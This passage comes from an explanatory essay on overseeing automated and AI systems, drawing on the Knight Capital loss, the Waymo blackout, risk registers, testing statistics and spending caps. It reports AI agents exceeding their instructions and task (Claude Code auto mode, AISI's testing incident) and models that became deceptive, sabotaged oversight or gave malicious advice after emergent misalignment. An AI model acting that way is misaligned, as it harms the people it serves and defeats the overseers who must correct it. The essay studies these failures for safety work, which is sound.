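Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three things people might expect from a supervisor. The least demanding is to take over when the AI reaches its limits. A supervisor may also have to find and correct the AI's errors. The most demanding is for the person and the AI to do better together than either would alone, which requires the person to override bad outputs and accept good ones. Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters failed at accepting good outputs when their AI was perfect.

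The framework is a guide to design, and its creators say the conditions for effective oversight are not yet understood. Few of the remedies have a measured effect on people who supervise agents. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect a line-by-line list of changes are less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without close review, but this may be because careful people are more inclined both to inspect changes and to review risky actions closely. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI. A company may therefore remove a pause that works because its customers complain.

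Selective escalation, in which software handles routine requests and passes only a few to people, has the best support so far. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated check allows or blocks each action, and the agent usually looks for a safer route after a block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

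Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if those reviews are rare and clear enough to get more attention than the testers gave.

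A supervisor also needs to know where to look, because a check that makes one kind of error easy to notice can leave others hidden. In the biology laboratory, the lead researcher checked one analysis with a simple graph of a walking fly's left and right legs, which should move in opposite directions. If they didn't, the researcher could see at a glance that something had gone wrong. But the graph could still look right if the agent had attached every label one video frame too early or too late.

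### Taking the blame

An organisation may keep a human supervisor who can prevent very little, just to have someone to hold responsible. Passi and Singh call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. The supervisor takes the blame for a failure and protects the companies that built and deployed the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

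Records can make a supervisor look responsible for an error even when nobody planned to deceive anyone. For example, a developer decides what an agent can do and what its requests look like. An employer connects the agent to the billing system, sets a target for finished work and names an employee as the supervisor. The employee approves 200 requests in a day, including an unreadable one that deletes customer records. The log shows the employee's name beside that approval, but leaves out that the request was unreadable, that the employer had set a target and that the employee approved 199 other requests that day.

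Blaming the employee is usually unfair for the same reasons that the supervision was ineffective. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on responsibility in human oversight, explains that people are normally morally responsible for an outcome only if they caused it and understood the situation well enough. These conditions correspond closely to causal power and epistemic access. In the experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with a drone crash than those who had one. The finding is about how people see their own part in a failure, and an employer or a court may see it differently.

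The employee may still deserve some blame. A supervisor who had the time, information and authority to stop the deletion but didn't bother to read the request failed at the job. To determine whether that happened, investigators need to know what the supervisor could see and do at the time, and a record of approvals alone is not enough to establish this.

Passi and Singh therefore recommend that organisations secure access to the relevant logs before they adopt an agent, and decide in advance who may halt it, withdraw its passwords or make it redo its work. They also want employers to treat supervision as part of the job, with its own hours and training, instead of adding it to a full workload.

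## Stopping a system in time and repairing the harm

A supervisor can prevent harm only if detecting a failure, understanding it and acting on it together take less time than the failure takes to cause harm. Suppose a coding agent changes the billing page at noon so that it charges some customers twice, and the company sends the charges to the bank at midnight. If staff notice at 6 p.m., take two hours to find the cause and need half an hour to remove the change, they finish at 8:30 p.m. and no customer loses money. If they notice at 10 p.m., they finish at 12:30 a.m., half an hour too late. Manheim and Homewood point out that an automatic control only has to react in time, while a person also needs time to understand the problem.

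In a petrol engine running at 3,000 revolutions a minute, each fuel injector fires about 25 times a second, or once every 40 milliseconds. People take about 200 milliseconds to react to even a simple signal, so about five injections would pass before anyone could respond. That leaves only two forms of supervision: engineers can build in limits, and a mechanic can read the fault record later.

A bank often has hours or days before a thief moves stolen money out of reach, so staff can review a payment after it has gone through and still reverse it. If the thief can withdraw the money within minutes, the bank has to rely on automatic checks before the transfer.

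A driverless car may have only a second to avoid a cyclist, which is too little time for a remote operator to help. But if the car has stopped behind a parked lorry, it can usually wait a minute for an operator to confirm that it may drive round it.

For a coding agent, the time to harm depends on where the agent works. If it works on a copy of the billing system, an engineer can take a week to review the result. On the live system, a deletion takes effect at once, so an engineer has to approve it beforehand or rely on a backup. A company can also release each new version to only 1% of its customers for the first day, so that staff have time to notice a fault while it affects few people. Lengthening the time to harm is often easier than making people react faster.

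### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the program that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. Knight settled with the US Securities and Exchange Commission without admitting or denying its findings. The Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when a counter showed that the order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg.

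In late July 2012, a technician installing new software missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. Any order with that setting would start Power Peg on the missed server, and without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending orders.

The first warning came at 8:01 a.m., and by the time the market opened at 9:30, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

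When trading began at 9:30, senior staff soon saw large holdings of shares building up in one account. They could not quickly tell where the shares came from, because several systems used the same account. The monitoring screen did not display the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers looked for the fault while the program was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off Power Peg on those servers too.

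By the time Knight stopped the orders, about 45 minutes after the market opened, 212 customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It had set a $2 million limit on the account, but no software enforced it. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit in less than a second.

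No person could have enforced the $2 million limit by watching a screen. But the losses grew as long as the program ran, so even a late stop would have helped. If the losses had grown evenly, stopping after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million. The SEC found that Knight had given its engineers no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The SEC also found that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. Such a control could have stopped the trading automatically, even if nobody at Knight remembered Power Peg. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. Because Knight lacked these basic safeguards, the case is weak evidence about the limits of competent supervision.

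### When stopping does harm

Knight would have done better to disconnect first and look for the cause afterwards. But for other systems, an abrupt stop can be as dangerous as the fault. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some driverless cars stopped in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025).

Software can have the same problem. Suppose an agent is converting 100,000 customer records to a new format, and someone stops it after 40,000. The old billing program cannot read the converted records, and the new one cannot read the rest. Databases handle simple cases with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. If a computer fails after taking £100 from one account and before adding it to another, the database returns the £100 to the first account. But a transaction covers only the systems that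 take part in it, so the database cannot recall any emails the agent has already sent to customers about the change.

Designers therefore have to decide in advance what state a system should end in when someone stops it. The database could return to its last complete version, and a car could park at the side of the road. Even a good choice depends on assumptions that can stop being true. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car that pulls over and waits for instructions, assuming that somebody nearby will notice the problem. That assumption may fail if the operator starts using the car for deliveries with nobody inside. Likewise, a plan for a passenger to take over in heavy rain fails if the passengers are children.

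### Twenty cars and one operator

A self-driving car that stops when it is unsure usually needs a person to help it continue. If one remote operator serves 20 cars, and each needs one minute of help an hour, the operator is busy 33% of the time and can answer most requests quickly.

Then a power cut puts out the traffic lights, and every car asks for help every five minutes. That makes 240 requests an hour, each taking a minute, so each hour brings the operator four hours of work, a load of 400%. The queue cannot grow forever, because a waiting car does not send a second request. But if each car drives for five minutes after an answer and then needs another, it will spend about 15 minutes of every 20 standing still.

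The company could employ four operators for every 20 cars, but on an ordinary day each would be busy only about 8% of the time. That would be expensive, and the long idle periods would be bad for the operators' attention. The average load of 33% was a poor guide because cars can need help at the same time. One cause can affect them all at once, as with the monitors that share a weakness.

### The San Francisco power cut

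On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of confirmation requests created a backlog.

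Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's transport regulator that some signals were dark by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose well above normal and answers slowed, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without outside help, as the regulator defines it, though more than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo noted that ordinary traffic and other drivers caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals.

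*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. arrived 40 minutes late because a stopped Waymo car held it up. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The overload had therefore spread from the remote agents to the hotline staff whom emergency crews needed to reach.

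During the San Francisco power cut, reports of stuck Waymo cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the company had suspended the service. Even when the decision to stop a fleet is quick, getting hundreds of cars off crowded streets takes hours. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. The city agencies acknowledged that they could not fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

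Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, said in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem." In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). Not every car is on the road at once, and most rarely need help, so this ratio may be ample on a normal day, but that doesn't show that it would be enough in a city-wide emergency.

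Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should speed up detection. It can also mark an area as blacked out, in which case cars there send fewer requests and cross more dark junctions without a human check. That is sensible if the cars can judge these crossings well enough on their own, but Waymo introduced the check as a precaution. The 7,000 crossings don't show whether the cars can do without it, because Waymo did not report how many involved a remote agent.

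### What people can undo

If nobody stops a failure in time, people may still be able to repair the harm. Manheim and Homewood say that some systems need no real-time supervision because their operators can correct errors later at an acceptably low cost. For this to work, someone must notice the error while a record of the earlier state still exists, and the error's effects must not have spread beyond the operator's reach.

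A backup can repair an error only if someone notices the error before the last clean copy is deleted. Suppose a company copies its customer database every midnight and keeps each copy for 30 days. If an agent deletes the database at 3 p.m. and staff notice at once, they can restore the midnight copy, though they lose 15 hours of new orders. If the agent instead corrupts a few addresses and nobody notices for 35 days, every remaining copy contains the corrupted addresses, so the smaller error is harder to repair.

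If a company charges a customer twice and the second charge leaves the customer unable to pay the rent, a refund does not undo the late fee or the landlord's complaint. Knight could get rid of its unwanted shares only by trading at the prices the market offered, which cost it the $460 million. Its trades had also distorted the prices at which other investors bought and sold. In 37 stocks, the price changed by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

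Some harms, such as a leaked secret or a death, cannot be undone, so they have to be prevented before the system acts. Often the best approach is to make an irreversible step reversible. A bank can hold an unusually large transfer for a day, and a company can have its agent move files to a folder that empties after a month instead of deleting them. Both measures slow the work somewhat, and speed is part of what people wanted from automation.

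### Learning from the first failure

Oversight after a failure can still help prevent the next one, but only if somebody detects and reports the first failure, and the people and organisations involved survive it.

Organisations can learn too little even from a failure that everyone notices. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised it for making only the changes that would prevent "the exact problem at hand from recurring". San Francisco also had a warning one evening in June 2025, when emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem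 only after the mayor sent a text message.

Firms also have reasons to keep failures quiet. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo refused at a January 2026 hearing to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the number three weeks later, but in February the city still lacked the data it wanted for disaster planning on where the cars had stopped and for how long. Manheim and Homewood warn that firms may avoid looking hard for their own failures, and they argue that the value of shared lessons is a strong reason not to let accidents go undisclosed.

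An operator can learn from a failure only if it survives, and this is the hardest limit to get around. Suppose a new system has 20 serious ways of failing, and its operator permanently fixes each one after it happens. The operator suffers at most 20 failures, which may be tolerable. But if one of them would destroy the company, learning from experience offers no protection against it. The 2012 loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and within a year its parent company had merged with another firm. Other brokers could learn from the SEC's findings, but a failure that harmed the whole market would have left fewer of them to learn.

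AISI responded better to its testing incident, in which agents went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) dates this activity to 25–28 July 2026. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving its systems. Staff began to review the agents' activity within minutes, and within about an hour they had ended all the test runs and isolated the machines. But detection had taken up to three days, because AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran.

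AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases this had depended on people's vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access, a risk it had judged acceptable with earlier models, and did not review that decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

The institute published its findings and used the pause in its riskiest tests to correct these weaknesses. It added the real-time monitoring it had lacked, and staff must now justify internet access for each test, which used to be granted by default. Designers must also assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task. They have to limit in advance what it could do and check that it can solve the task in the intended way. By 1 October, AISI had resumed most of its testing, and later that month it published a further analysis of the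 agents' behaviour.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed similar incidents in their own tests. Public reports like these let organisations learn from failures they have not had themselves, but the lessons can go out of date as models improve. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published less than two weeks after the tests resumed, warned that rapid progress had already outpaced several practices for overseeing the most advanced systems.

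## Risks that nobody has identified

AISI had considered the risk of giving its agents internet access before they misused it. Other failures come from risks that nobody has considered, and supervision is poorly suited to these because it starts from a list of identified risks, which companies call a risk register. Manheim and Homewood propose a template for documenting supervision that links each safeguard to the register entries it addresses. If a company's register includes "coding agent deletes customer records", the company can set up a backup, a permission rule and a monitor. A failure that is not in the register gets no safeguards of its own, although one meant for another risk may happen to catch it.

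*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes engineers' systematic methods for identifying risks. In a hazard and operability study, a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a design. For an infusion pump, "no flow", "more flow" and "less flow" cover much of what can go wrong with the fluid. For a coding agent, "more edits" reveals little, because the harm depends on what the edits do in other systems. Ziosi and colleagues write that engineers developed these methods for bounded, predictable systems and that general-purpose AI strains them.

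Companies can also consult existing catalogues of AI risks, but these may seem more complete than they are. Many databases of past incidents rely on voluntary reports, which favour incidents that attracted public attention, and no such database can include a kind of failure that has not happened yet.

### How an incomplete list distorts the figures

Manheim and Homewood suggest coverage × detection × remediation as a simple measure of supervision when no better one is available. One way to use it is with expected harm, which is the probability of each failure multiplied by the damage it would do. Coverage is then the share of expected harm that the safeguards address. Detection is the share of that covered harm that somebody notices, and remediation is the share of the noticed harm that people prevent or repair.

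Suppose a company's safeguards cover 90% of the expected harm from the risks on its list, detect 90% of what they cover and remedy 80% of what they detect. If the list is complete, the safeguards avert 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%, of all expected harm. If unlisted risks carry as much expected harm as listed ones, the safeguards cover only 45% of the total and avert about 32%. The company can't tell from its records which figure is right, because it has counted only the failures it knew to look for.

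The 32% figure is based on the assumption that the safeguards do nothing about unlisted risks, which is usually too pessimistic. For example, a backup can restore deleted files no matter what deleted them. If general safeguards like this avert 30% of the unlisted harm, the overall figure rises to about 47%.

Ziosi and colleagues note that many AI safeguards have no long record of use, so the figures for detection and remediation are uncertain too. A company can plant errors to help measure detection, but only errors that someone has already thought of.

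Having two teams search for risks separately gives a rough check on whether the list is complete. Suppose one team finds 20 risks and the other finds 15, with 10 risks on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's risks. If it has also found half of all risks, the total is 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the obvious risks and miss the obscure ones. It also doesn't measure how much harm each risk could do.

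### Risk, uncertainty and radical uncertainty

A bank that has processed millions of card payments can estimate how many of the next million will be fraudulent and budget for the loss. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished such measurable risk from uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. For example, a company may know that a new agent could leak passwords but have no basis for judging whether the chance is 1% or 0.001%. In 2020 John Kay and Mervyn King used "radical uncertainty" for situations in which people cannot even list the possible events. Knight's uncertainty corresponds roughly to known unknowns, and radical uncertainty to unknown unknowns.

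In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that advanced AI involves both. They contrast AI with medicine. A new drug may damage the liver, but doctors already know what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and what it costs to treat, so the main question is how often the drug will cause it. Medicine took more than a century to develop the standard vocabularies, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that made this possible.

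Nobody can calculate the expected harm of an event they can't describe, but a company can still add an "anything else" entry to its risk register and estimate its likelihood from past incidents. If 3 of its last 20 serious incidents were not in the register beforehand, it might expect about 15% of future ones to be surprises too. This is a sensible start, but it estimates only the frequency of surprises, not their severity. Carpenter and colleagues warn against what Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far. The estimate also becomes less useful whenever the company gives its agents new tools, because the past incidents then come from a different system.

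### What a clean test record proves

Even without a complete list of risks, testers can catch failures they never imagined by using a system as its customers would and looking for any bad result. They can then use statistics to estimate an upper limit on how common the remaining failures are.

Suppose each use of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n tests without a failure is

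(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. That happens when pn is ln 20, or about 3, so the bound is about 3/n.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If customers use the system a million times a day, that rate would mean 300 failures a day, though the true number may be zero. Whether this uncertainty is acceptable depends on what a failure does. It may be fine for a program that tidies up documents, but not for one that sets drug doses.

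The calculation depends mainly on the tests resembling real use. Suppose a company tests its billing agent only on accounts in pounds and then opens an office in Japan, where prices are in whole yen. If 1% of uses now involve yen and half of those go wrong, the agent fails 5,000 times in a million uses, and more tests in pounds would never reveal the problem.

The tests must also be independent, since 10,000 slightly different versions of one request provide much less evidence than 10,000 separate requests. The system must stay the same, so a new version of the model needs a new set of tests. The testers must be able to recognise a failure, and the biologists nearly missed one when their agent measured a single fly. An AI model that detects signs of a test may also behave differently in ordinary use.

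### A billion hours without a failure

Some systems must be more reliable than any practical amount of testing could prove. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discuss an often-quoted standard for airliners of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They calculate that even at that rate, one critical system in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

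By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once per billion hours would take three billion hours of running without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce that to about 340 years.

Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini compared test data for a command-and-control system after its 40th failure and after its 130th. The total testing time had grown almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so the remaining ones cause failures less often and are harder to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out takes another long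 period of testing.

In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then about the test itself, such as whether it simulates the surroundings correctly and recognises every failure. They also said they had not set one numerical limit for all software, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Where proof cannot be obtained, they saw three honest options: use the system with limited confidence, do not use it, or openly accept a less demanding requirement.

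Evidence about how a program works can sometimes make up for a shortage of tests. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), by Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, starts from the fact that a program without faults never fails. Suppose experts have good grounds for 90% confidence that a program has no faults, and believe that a fault would make it fail once in 1,000 uses. After 3,000 uses without a failure, their confidence should rise above 99%.

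This reasoning applies to a short program that experts can analyse completely, but not to a language model, which is known to make mistakes. The reasoning may also apply to the permission software around the model, which is a good reason to keep that software small.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Developers can do better than the 3/n rule if they know which behaviour they are worried about. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a method that predicts failures too rare to show up in a test. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so even a request it nearly always handles well may have a small chance of a bad answer. The researchers measure this chance for each request in a test set, then use the riskiest requests to estimate how much riskier the worst ones will be in a larger set.

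The forecast assumes that risk grows in a regular way as the number of requests increases. If the chance of a bad answer is written as 10^(−k), then k for the riskiest request tends to shrink by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in a typical hundred has a one in 10,000 chance of a bad answer (k = 4), and the worst in a typical thousand has a one in 1,000 chance (k = 3), so that k falls by a quarter. If the pattern continues, k will be 2.25 for the worst of 10,000 requests and about 1.7 for the worst of 100,000, which means a chance of about 1 in 50. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

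One test of the method used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When 900 requests were used to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the figure was 72%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release a model that needs more work. The method also forecast fairly accurately how often models would choose to seek power or avoid being switched off in multiple-choice questions, though a model's answers may not match what it does when it acts.

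A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer who has seen no bad answers would otherwise have little basis for an estimate. The forecasts extended to at most 1,000 times as many requests as the tests, whereas popular models receive billions. Jones and colleagues also assumed that real requests resemble the test requests, but attackers have good reason to send different ones. The method helps estimate the chance of a behaviour that somebody has already named, but it can't forecast one that nobody has thought to look for.

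### Tests and policies for known risks

Most safety tests check for risks that researchers already understand. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models.

| What the benchmark looks for | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Known risks with fixed tests | Whether a model answers a set list of harmful requests | 170 |
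| New forms of a known risk | Automatic variations on requests that get past a model's safeguards | 33 |
| Problems known from other research but seldom treated as safety risks | Worse performance on data unlike the training data | 5 |
| Risks that nobody had anticipated | Herd behaviour among several interacting models | 2 |

Only 72 of the 210 stated which risks they left out. Without that information, a buyer may take a good score as evidence that a model is safe in general.

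The review probably overstates the neglect. A benchmark needs fixed questions so that people can compare results, which makes it a poor tool for finding surprises. Developers also explore their models informally, which the review did not count.

Their published policies contain few commitments to explore either. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 developers' safety frameworks, which set out how each company plans to prevent catastrophic harm. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report that all 12 scored between 0% and 10% on identifying unknown risks. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 suggested that their testing might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but no company committed to a process for finding unknown risks. The median overall score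 was only 18%, but few other parts of the frameworks were this weak at every company.

These scores measure written commitments, so a company that searches widely without promising to would still score badly. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended testing in 2022, but the framework scored by Stelling and colleagues did not commit the company to it. They did not assess the version of the framework that Anthropic released in February 2026. Written commitments still matter to outsiders, because a company in a hurry can drop an informal search without anyone outside knowing.

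### A surprise from insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit research group, reported an unexpected failure that their own training had caused. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they found it.

The group wanted to know how well language models can describe their own behavior. It had already trained models on examples of risky choices, and the models had then correctly described themselves as risk-seeking. The researchers then trained models including OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security weakness. None of the examples described the code as insecure. The researchers expected the models to write insecure code and perhaps to say that they did.

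The model did write insecure code, and it rated the code's security at 15 out of 100. But when the researchers asked how well aligned it was with human values, it gave itself only 40 out of 100. It refused to give them a recipe for napalm. When they asked harmless questions, such as what to do about boredom or an annoying husband, it suggested taking expired medicine and poisoning the husband, and it also said that AI should enslave humans. It gave clearly malicious answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did so.

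Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment", and Betley told Quanta Magazine that it was "a totally accidental finding". According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the effect did not appear when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The context in which the model supplied insecure code therefore seems to have mattered.

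A standard safety check could easily have missed the problem, because testers often check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and this model refused to give a napalm recipe. A company that had accidentally trained a model on poor code would have had no reason to test how it answered questions about husbands.

Once researchers knew about emergent misalignment, they quickly learned a good deal about it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. They also found an internal pattern in GPT-4o, which they called a "toxic persona", and could strengthen or weaken the misbehaviour by adjusting it. In some cases they could detect this pattern before the misbehaviour appeared in the model's answers. Further training on about 200 harmless examples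 removed the misbehaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web pages for the source of such patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Later findings have been less consistent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time in models trained on medical, financial or sports data. But *Position* (2026), which argues that research of this kind needs stronger evidence, found rates of about 5% after training on harmless preferences about art or on crude humour, similar to some rates reported for insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended heavily on minor features of the training data, and that the apparent quick cure was largely a side effect of differences in answer length. *Not All Misalignment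 Is Alike* (2026) adds that a low overall rate can hide large changes in particular behaviours. Nearly two years after the discovery, researchers knew that the risk existed but still disagreed about how robust the effect was and how best to measure it.

The case also shows that a safeguard can work even when nobody has identified the cause of the harmful behavior. A filter that blocks advice to poison people would stop the answer about the husband even if its designers had never heard of emergent misalignment. It would help less with subtler changes. When Wang and colleagues trained models that exploited loopholes in real coding tasks, the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly malicious.

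### Does the argument prove too much?

Unknown risks alone do not make supervision unreliable. Every new technology has risks that nobody has identified, including new medicines, aircraft and bridges, and people have learned to use many of these technologies safely.

Medicines show why unknown risks are often tolerable. Suppose a drug causes an unforeseen reaction in one patient in 10,000. A trial with 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of producing no cases. Doctors may discover the reaction only after the drug is on sale, but they can then warn patients or stop prescribing it. Some people suffer, but the reaction does not spread to people who never took the drug, and the drug does not change while doctors learn about it.

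The same approach works for many uses of AI. Manheim and Homewood accept that some uses need no oversight, and give a text-based adventure game as an arguable example. If a coding agent works on a copy of the billing system, the system's owners can tolerate failures they did not foresee.

Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can always rely on the gradual learning that made older industries safer, because advanced AI could cause irreversible or worldwide harm and its abilities can improve quickly and unpredictably. They add that an advanced system, unlike a drug, might hide what it can do, and that competition may push companies to put speed before safety.

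The argument from unknown risks applies to particular systems rather than to new technology in general. It is strongest for a system that can act widely, cause permanent damage and change faster than people gain experience with it. A company that wants to reject the argument for its own agent should be able to explain how much harm the worst surprise would do and why the company would survive it.

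### Testing without a fixed list

Open-ended testing, in which testers explore what a system does without deciding beforehand which failures to look for, can reveal an unknown risk before anybody gets hurt. Betley and colleagues did this when they asked their model harmless questions. Yu and colleagues recommend having software generate unusual requests, letting several models interact, and giving outsiders a way to report the failures they find. They cite earlier research in which large numbers of test questions written by language models revealed that some problems get worse as models grow.

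Carpenter and colleagues propose a different way to search, which is to write detailed stories about disasters that have not happened. They base this on an exercise that the American government's terrorism insurance programme ran for insurers. The programme described a radioactive bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, down to the wind direction, and asked each insurer to estimate its losses. For AI, one group would write a story and a separate group of insurance specialists would estimate the disaster's probability and cost. The first group would then write another story, adding to the set of imagined disasters each round. Keeping the groups separate matters because people who have invented a vivid disaster may overestimate its likelihood.

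The exercise can also reduce unnecessary fear, since some frightening ideas look much less likely when somebody has to explain each step. But nobody has shown that it would predict AI disasters well. Its mathematical model assumes that people never forget an imagined event and that they record it in enough detail to assign it a value.

Open-ended testing is most useful when an unexpected behaviour happens fairly often, testers can recognise it as a failure and the developer has time to fix it before release. Emergent misalignment met all three conditions, because the answers were obviously malicious and appeared within a modest number of questions. Testing would probably miss a failure that occurs once in a billion uses, or only when thousands of agents trade with one another. It might also miss a capability that a model conceals, as Carpenter and colleagues point out.

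Littlewood and Strigini's finding about debugging probably applies here too. Open-ended testing is likely to find the most common surprises in its first weeks, and each later one will take longer to find. A long period with no new discoveries is therefore good evidence that few common surprises remain in the conditions tested, but weak evidence about whether a rare disaster could happen.

### Caps that limit any loss

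A cap reduces the harm from a failure even if nobody foresaw its cause. The safety cage around an industrial robot protects people outside it whether the arm swings because of a software bug, a worn sensor or something nobody has thought of. Manheim and Homewood also mention the limits on altitude, speed and weather within which pilots may use automatic flight guidance. They note that people still have to monitor such systems and that human error can cause failures.

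A company can cap an AI agent's permissions, spending, speed or scale. An agent that can spend at most £500 a day cannot spend £50,000 in a day, whatever the mistake is. A limit of ten changes an hour gives staff time to notice a problem. If only 1% of customers use a new version, a failure in that version will usually reach only those customers.

These caps are the best general answer to unknown causes, as long as they apply to the total across all agents. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a limit of £500 a day. The agents use the same model, so one unforeseen fault could affect all of them at once and cost £500,000 a day. If nobody notices for ten days, the loss reaches £5 million without any agent exceeding its limit. A company that can afford to lose only £20,000 needs to cap the agents' combined spending at that amount until somebody checks it.

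The company also has to enforce the cap with something the agent cannot change. Knight Capital's $2 million limit did not help because no software enforced it. If a coding agent can edit the program that counts its spending, an unforeseen fault could also remove the cap.

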